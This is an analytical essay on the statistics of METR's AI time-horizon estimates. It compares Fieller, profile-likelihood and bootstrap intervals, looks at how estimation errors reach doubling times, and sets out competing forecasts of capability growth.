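The right-hand side grows with distance from the pivot, so the interval extends further on the side away from the pivot. If the slope is less than 1.96 standard errors from zero, the interval has no upper limit.

Fieller's method needs a finite slope, so it cannot handle the original two-length data. With one failure among the 1-hour runs, the estimate is 52 hours and the methods give:

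| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Wald, in hours | −137 to 242 hours |
| Wald, in log hours | 1.4 to 1,950 hours |
| Fieller | 7.9 hours upward, with no limit |
| Profile likelihood | 8.7 hours upward, with no limit |

The last two rows count only curves that slope downward, but there is so little evidence about the slope that the data are also consistent with slightly rising curves. The first Wald interval includes negative horizons and the second includes 90 minutes, although the AI model completed three of its four 16-hour runs. Both intervals also have upper limits that the data don't support.

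Fieller's method works well on a case closer to METR's. This example uses the curve for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.41, on the hypothetical suite used earlier. It counts each unit of METR's family weight as one independent run, for a total of 120. The Wald interval, computed in log hours, is 4 to 36 hours. Fieller's is 5 to 68 hours, close to the 5.3 to 66 hours that METR got from its bootstrap. The match is partly luck, since the upper limit would be 83 hours with a total weight of 106 and 58 hours with a total weight of 134. But it suggests that most of the lopsidedness in METR's interval comes from dividing by an uncertain slope.

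### What a bootstrap does with copies that separate

METR's bootstrap resamples families, tasks and runs, and recalculates the family weights for each resampled dataset. The 95 percent interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the horizons estimated from these datasets. According to METR (2026), reproducing the whole analysis takes roughly 300,000 logistic fits, most of them for these intervals.

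The method has a large advantage over the plain profile interval because it accounts for which tasks happened to be in the suite. It is weak when successes and failures no longer overlap in some copies. For example, a copy without failures has no horizon, so the analyst has to decide how to handle it.

The two-length example shows how much that decision matters. Suppose the analyst resamples the runs at each length separately. The 1-hour runs always succeed. The four 16-hour runs contain no failure in 32 percent of the copies. In nearly all the other copies, they contain both outcomes, so the maximum likelihood horizon is 16 hours.

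| How the analyst treats the copies | 95% bootstrap interval |
|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, no failures counted as an infinite horizon | 16 hours upward, with no limit |
| Maximum likelihood, copies without failures dropped | 16 to 16 hours |
| Ridge with C = 1, copies without failures dropped | 11 to 47 hours |
| Firth, all copies kept | 10 to 256 hours |

The second row is perfectly precise but worthless. The last two rows are more dangerous because they look reasonable. The Firth correction gives every copy a finite horizon, so the program finishes without a warning and the analyst never learns that a third of the copies contained no information about the upper end. The limit of 256 hours is the value the correction returns for 44 successes in 44 runs. The penalized profile interval for the same Firth fit extends to 420 million hours.

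Analysts who bootstrap a horizon should therefore report the share of resamples that contain no failures. If that share exceeds 2.5 percent, the correct upper limit is infinite, even if the penalized refits give finite values.

### How wide the published intervals are

METR's intervals were once about a factor of two in each direction, but they widened as the suite ran out of hard tasks. On the first suite, of about 170 tasks, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper limit is 4.2 times the estimate, and the estimate is 2.7 times the lower limit. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Adding tasks did help, lowering the upper limit for Opus 4.5 to 2.3 times the estimate on the larger Time Horizon 1.1 suite.

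The gain did not last, because AI models improved faster than the suite did. For Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, the upper limit was more than five times the estimate.

METR then put Claude Mythos Preview at no less than 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The upper limit is 6.5 times the lower one, compared with more than 12 times for Opus 4.6, so the stronger model has the narrower interval even though it is nearer the end of the suite. A steeper fitted curve would explain this. On the hypothetical suite, again with a total weight of 120, Fieller's method gives 8 to 67 hours for a 16-hour horizon with a slope of 0.6. That is narrower than the 5 to 68 hours for a 12-hour horizon with a slope of 0.41, although fewer tasks lie beyond the horizon to support it. The width of the interval, like any extrapolation from the fit, depends on the slope the fit happened to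 find, so a narrow interval is poor evidence that METR measured Mythos Preview better than Opus 4.6.

Readers often compare two AI models by checking whether their intervals overlap, which makes the comparison look less certain than it is. METR bootstraps each model separately, so the intervals include errors that the models share. METR says the error bars for relative comparisons are somewhat smaller, though still too wide for a 10 or 20 percent lead to mean much. A better comparison would resample the same task families for both models, refit both curves to each resample, and compute an interval for the ratio of the two estimates.

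### Runs that are not independent

The plain profile method treats every run as independent. Nguyen and Fithian call this assumption "certainly wrong" for METR's data, since runs on the same task usually all succeed or all fail. They rightly add that the fitted curve may still be good, but the interval around it will be too narrow.

One fix is to use a beta-binomial likelihood, as METR did in one of its alternative fits and Nguyen and Fithian did in theirs. Suppose again that the 44 runs in the two-length example came from five 1-hour tasks and one 16-hour task. With METR's correlation of 0.1, the profile interval widens to between 9.3 hours and roughly 700 million hours. With a correlation of 0.6, a flat curve can no longer be rejected, and the interval has no upper limit.

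Scaling the deviance is cruder and easier. The analyst divides the deviance, which here is twice the drop in log-likelihood, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, the factor by which a correlation of ρ reduces the information in m runs. A correlation of 0.1 gives a factor of 1.7 for sets of eight runs and 1.3 for sets of four. In the two-length example, dividing by 1.7 leaves the interval with no upper end, while dividing by 1.3 barely preserves it, because the scaled deviance reaches 3.88 and the cutoff is 3.84. The factor is hard to choose here because the two lengths have different numbers of runs. The beta-binomial fit avoids the choice by treating each task according to its own number of runs.

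Neither repair accounts for families, whose tasks also tend to succeed or fail together. To do so, the analyst can resample whole families, as in METR's bootstrap, and record for each copy twice the drop in log-likelihood from its maximum to its value at the horizon estimated from the full data. The value that 95 percent of the copies stay below then replaces 3.84. This keeps the lopsided shape of the profile interval and bases its width on the variation between families. It does not work for a suite with only one or two families of long tasks, because many copies will contain no long tasks. In the six-task version of the example, a third of the copies would lack the 16-hour task.

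Family weights also affect the profile interval, because the 3.84 cutoff assumes that the log-likelihood is on the scale of real observations. With weights that sum to 1, as METR's apparently did, the statistic for a flat curve in the two-length example would be 0.11 instead of 5.05. The profile interval would then include every horizon, and the analyst might conclude that the data were useless when only the weights were wrong. Rescaling the weights, as the Firth correction also requires, fixes this and keeps a large number of repeated runs from making the interval too narrow.

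## From fitted horizons to trends and forecasts

Forecasters usually estimate a 50% horizon for each AI model first. They then fit a least-squares line to the logarithms of those horizons against release dates and calculate the doubling time from its slope.

The first step ignores release dates, so nothing in it forces the points onto a line. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and call it "entirely empirical" for this reason. But the newest AI models have the least certain horizons, and they sit at the end of the line, where a point most influences the slope.

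### How errors reach the doubling time

Write the line as log₂ h = a + b × d, where d is the release date in months. The doubling time is then 1/b. If each AI model's log horizon is wrong by e doublings, the slope changes by

change in b = Σ(d − d̄)e / Σ(d − d̄)²

where d̄ is the average release date. When e is the same for every AI model, the numerator is zero. Horizons that are all 2.3 times too long therefore give the correct doubling time. They still bring forward the date at which the line reaches any given horizon, by 1.2 doublings, or nearly five months if horizons double every four months.

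METR's old penalty made some horizons 25 percent too long. That error equals 0.32 doublings, or 1.3 months of progress at a four-month doubling time. If the error grows steadily from zero to 25 percent over two years, the fitted trend rises by 6.32 doublings instead of 6. Its slope is then 5 percent too steep, and the estimated doubling time is 3.8 months instead of 4.

The next table compares this pattern of error with others. It assumes 13 AI models, one every two months for two years, with a true doubling time of four months.

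| Error in the horizons | Measured doubling time | Line's forecast a year after the last release |
|---|---|---|
| All 25% too long | 4.0 months | 25% too long |
| Growing evenly from zero to 25% | 3.8 months | 40% too long |
| Last three 25% too long | 3.8 months | 31% too long |
| Only the last 25% too long | 3.9 months | 11% too long |
| Only the last 56% too long | 3.8 months | 24% too long |

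The bottom row corresponds to Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 36 percent when METR (2026) adjusted it for errors in task length. The adjustment barely changed the 50% horizons of AI models before Claude Opus 4.5, so the error changes the slope of the trend. The doubling time still changes by only about five days, because the line is also fitted to 12 other points. A forecast that starts from the newest AI model instead of the line includes the full 56 percent overestimate.

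### How steady the measured trend has been

In a reanalysis published on November 29, 2026, ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation tried, which is less than 12 days for a doubling time of four months. Some of the same variations changed the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The formula predicts this contrast for errors that affect most AI models alike.

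ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias that might change the slope of the trend. If METR gives harder tasks to more skilled people, its long tasks look shorter than they would if the same people had timed every task. Suppose the extra skill halves the time for a 17-hour task and makes no difference on a 1-minute task, with the effect growing evenly in between. Ten doublings of task length would then look like nine, and the measured doubling time would be 11 percent too long. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

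The estimated doubling time has varied by much more than 10 percent depending on the dates chosen. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 135 days for 2025 up to August, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. After METR changed its task suite in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* reported a doubling every four months for AI models from 2024 and 2025, and every three months for those from 2025 alone. The estimate for 2025 had fallen from 135 days to about 90 in under half a year, as new models and tasks were added. Horizons grow 3.3-fold a year with a doubling time of 210 days, 6.5-fold with 135 and nearly 17-fold with 90.

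A single year is too short to support such distinctions. Suppose an AI model comes out every two months, the true doubling time for horizons is four months, and each estimate scatters around the trend line by half a doubling. A one-year window gives a 95 percent range for the doubling time of 2.9 to 6.4 months. A two-year window narrows the range to 3.5 to 4.7 months, both because it has more points and because they are spread over more time.

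Other measures support the view that progress sped up, though on similar kinds of work. *METR Time Horizons* notes that Epoch AI's capabilities index also began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024. Epoch AI found acceleration in three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and companies can easily train models. It found none on WeirdML, but it could have missed a change because it had only about a year of earlier results to compare.

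The 80% horizon is a useful check on the newest points. It is usually closer than the 50% horizon to the pivot length, so an error in the slope moves it less. When the first estimate for Opus 4.6 came out, a commenter on *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that its 80% horizon lay on a straight line through those of o3 and GPT-5.2, while its 50% horizon had jumped. The fit still included the penalty then, which explains part of the discrepancy. A jump in one horizon without the other is a sign that the slope has changed, and an analyst should find out why before treating the jump as faster progress.

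### The same past, different futures

A stable doubling time assumes a straight-line trend, which may be the wrong shape. Moss fitted four trajectories to the results on METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite for AI models up to GPT-5.2, from December 2025. In the first, ability rises in a straight line over time, so horizons grow exponentially. Growth speeds up in the second and third, a quadratic and a power law, and levels off in the fourth. All four fitted about equally well. Their scores for predicting held-out results differed by at most about 6 points on a log scale, and their squared errors were almost identical, at 0.067.

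Forecasts from the levelling-off curve almost never reached a horizon of one month, while those from the other curves eventually passed any threshold. Moss concluded that the choice among the curves depends on the forecaster's prior beliefs.

Kwa objected that METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. When Moss added the older AI models, the gap in scores narrowed to about 3 points, but there was also a kink around the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that no single smooth curve follows well. The older data didn't settle the question, and a forecaster who believes progress changed pace in 2024 has little reason to give that data much weight.

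The following table starts from a 12-hour horizon in February 2026 and a four-month doubling time. It shows how many years the horizon takes to reach three lengths if each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the same time, or 10 percent more.

| Horizon reached | Doublings speed up | Doublings stay the same | Doublings slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 1.1 years | 1.3 years | 1.5 years |
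| One working year (2,000 hours) | 1.8 years | 2.5 years | 3.4 years |
| 125 working years | 2.6 years | 4.8 years | 9.8 years |

The shape of the trend hardly affects the forecast for the first threshold but is the largest influence on the forecast for the last. Past data are a weak guide to that shape. If doublings had already been speeding up at this rate for two years, the horizons would have differed from the best straight line by less than 15 percent, well within the error of a single estimate. Past data also can't reveal a slowdown that begins after the last data point.

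Changing the definition of a horizon shifts the forecast date comparatively little, because shortening every horizon by a constant factor adds only a fixed number of doublings before the threshold is reached. Moss worked through a forecast that gives the two accelerating curves equal weight and sets the threshold at 125 years with 80 percent success. The average date was June 2030 for tasks of typical difficulty and April 2031 for randomly picked tasks, for which Moss's horizons were roughly ten times shorter. With the straight line, the same switch delayed the date by about 1.7 years.

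Whether growth is exponential also depends on the unit. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that claims about the size or speed of improvement need a scale on which one unit always means the same gain, as one degree of temperature does, and that AI capability has no such scale. The flat region that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes is an example. A trend in human working time can still be useful for forecasting what AI models will do in hours of work, but a straight line in that unit is poor evidence that the underlying ability grows steadily.

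### METR's longer tasks

The November 20, 2026, update by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially but that AI models remained weaker at work requiring judgment than at coding. For example, METR asked AI models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The exponential trend is therefore best read as applying to work whose results are easy to check.

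Even a few long tasks can greatly improve a frontier estimate. The next table uses the hypothetical suite from earlier sections and an AI model with a 60-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6. It shows how much adding 20 runs to 200 independent runs would reduce the standard error of the model's log horizon.

| Additional runs | Standard error | Approximate 95% range for a 60-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
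| None | 1.00 doubling | 15 to 230 hours |
| 20, spread over the existing lengths | 0.96 doublings | 16 to 220 hours |
| 20, spread from 30 to 480 hours | 0.56 doublings | 28 to 130 hours |

An evaluator would need about 440 more runs at the existing lengths to match the bottom row. The new runs in that row help because they fall on both sides of the 50% horizon, which moves the pivot length from 7 hours to 15 and gives much better information about the slope. However, they need to come from separate tasks.

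The calculation also assumes that METR knows the lengths of the new tasks and that success keeps falling at the same rate beyond 30 hours. Either assumption could be wrong. Few people will spend weeks on a timed task, so more of the lengths will be estimates. Difficulty could also rise more slowly or more quickly with length beyond the present tasks, so Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading horizons alongside a plot of each task's estimated difficulty against its length, which would show such a change. The METR update includes an appendix on horizon diagnostics.

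A new suite can also distort the trend. If METR estimated older AI models' horizons on the old tasks and newer ones' on longer tasks, any difference between the two scales would look like a change in the pace of progress. An evaluator can avoid this by running several older AI models on the new tasks and comparing their horizons on the two suites. AI models in the middle of the range are the most informative because both suites can measure them well.

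### Fitting the curves and the trend together

An ordinary trend line gives every AI model's horizon equal weight, whether the estimate is accurate to within a factor of two or a factor of five. One alternative is to weight each estimate by the inverse of its variance. An interval of a factor of two in each direction corresponds to a standard error of 0.51 doublings, while the interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, corresponds to 0.93. Opus 4.6 would therefore count 30 percent as much as a model with the narrower interval. If true horizons also scatter around the trend by half a doubling, the figure rises to 46 percent.

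Precision weighting can make progress look slower when each AI model has its own slope. For a strong AI model, a curve that happens to be too steep shortens the estimated horizon and narrows its interval, so underestimates get more weight. Calculating the weights from a shared slope avoids most of this problem.

Another option is to treat the top AI models' horizons as lower bounds. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at no less than 16 hours. Entering exactly 16 hours would make the fitted trend too low if the true figure were longer, and leaving the model out would discard evidence that it is strong. Statisticians handle such censored values by calculating how probable it is, under each possible trend, that the value exceeds the bound. Mythos Preview appeared about two months after Opus 4.6. Starting from 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a standard deviation of half a doubling, the probability of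 a horizon above 16 hours is 40 percent if horizons double every seven months, 57 percent if they double every four and 69 percent if they double every three. The bound therefore favours a three-month doubling time over a seven-month one by 1.7 to 1, which is weak evidence but a fair reading of what METR reported.

A one-step fit such as Moss's estimates the trend in ability directly from the runs, together with the AI models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties, so it doesn't need a separate rule for lower bounds. Each AI model's ability is the trend's value at its release date plus a random term, so the trend acts as a prior on the horizon. If an AI model solves nearly every task in the suite, its estimate therefore comes mostly from the trend.

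In the two-length example, the model succeeds in 40 of 40 runs at 1 hour and 3 of 4 at 16 hours. Suppose the slope is free and a trend fitted to other AI models predicts this model's horizon with a standard deviation of half a doubling.

| Horizon the trend predicts | Most probable horizon after the 44 runs |
|---|---|
| 4 hours | 8 hours |
| 30 hours | 29 hours |
| 300 hours | 290 hours |

The runs contradict a predicted horizon of 4 hours and double the estimate, but they barely change predictions of 30 or 300 hours. They therefore act as a lower bound that the analyst doesn't have to choose. Because the runs barely change high predictions, the 290-hour estimate is not evidence that the trend was right. Analysts who publish one-step estimates should show alongside them what each AI model's own runs support. Otherwise, readers will take points that lie neatly on a line as confirmation of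 the trend.

A one-step fit must also assume a shape for the trend, and a wrong shape distorts the horizons too. Comparing several shapes, as Moss did, is the best protection against this. Two-step estimates are easier to inspect and have worked well for AI models in the middle of the range, where the two approaches should nearly agree.

Forecasters can avoid some of the extrapolation by predicting success rates at fixed task lengths. Nguyen and Fithian plot these rates against release date for seven lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours. With a shared slope of 0.6 and a doubling time of four months, the odds of success at any length multiply by about six each year. An AI model with a 12-hour horizon should complete 44 percent of 16-hour tasks, and its successor a year later about 83 percent. An evaluator can check that prediction on existing tasks, but can't check a predicted 100-hour horizon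 on a suite whose longest tasks take 30 hours.

### One forecast under different fits

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* explains how Cotra forecast, in January 2026, the longest 50% horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra raised the median to 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster than that trend, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. By March, after the estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, Cotra considered the forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

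The fit and the doubling time determine how far Opus 4.6 should have moved this forecast. The table extrapolates each estimate of the model's horizon from its release in early February to the end of December, almost 11 months later.

| Fit for Opus 4.6 | Its 50% horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With METR's old penalty | 14.5 hours | 42 hours | 94 hours | 176 hours |
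| Corrected | 12 hours | 35 hours | 78 hours | 145 hours |
| One slope for all AI models | 8 h 20 min | 24 hours | 54 hours | 101 hours |
| Corrected, adjusted for errors in task length | 7 h 38 min | 22 hours | 50 hours | 93 hours |

With the shared slope and the old seven-month trend, the forecast is exactly Cotra's original median. With the old penalty and the same trend, it is just above the 80th percentile. Changing the fit changes the forecast by a factor of 1.9 in every column, or 3.7 months of progress at a four-month doubling time, while changing the doubling time changes it by a factor of more than four in every row. Cotra's conclusion that the original forecast was too low is therefore reasonable under any of these fits if horizons double every four months or faster, but doubtful under most of them if the seven-month trend still held.

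All the figures in the table are probably biased upward, because they start from the AI model with the longest estimated horizon, and luck likely raised that estimate. Starting from the trend line's value in February would reduce this bias.

Some prominent forecasters have since turned to other evidence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use five simple methods that don't extrapolate the trend in time horizons. These draw on measures such as the pace of AI research, staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work, and Epoch AI's index. Their largest piece of evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. These forecasts depend little on METR's choice of curve, though they are as sensitive as ever to the choice of trajectory. The simple methods give dates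 from July 2027 to mid-2028 for an AI system that could replace the best human researchers. Publishing the results side by side lets readers see how much they depend on the method.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, challenges extrapolated horizons by comparing them with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. Naam converts scores on Epoch AI's index into METR-style 80% horizons and finds them 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same AI models, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the frontier on September 1, the conversion gives 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of 12 minutes.

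A gap of that size at 80% success need not mean an equal gap in typical ability. Suppose 15% of the tasks staff give an AI model are impossible as set. To succeed on 80% overall, it must complete 94% of the rest. That doubles the required log-odds, and at a slope of 0.6 it makes the 80% horizon five times shorter. If messier work also lowers the slope to 0.4, the 80% horizon becomes about 25 times shorter, even though the 50% horizon on the feasible tasks is unchanged. These percentages are invented, and Naam discusses impossible tasks among the objections. Naam's comparison is still a good reason not to apply an extrapolated 80% horizon to everyday work. A company would do better to measure its own success rates there.
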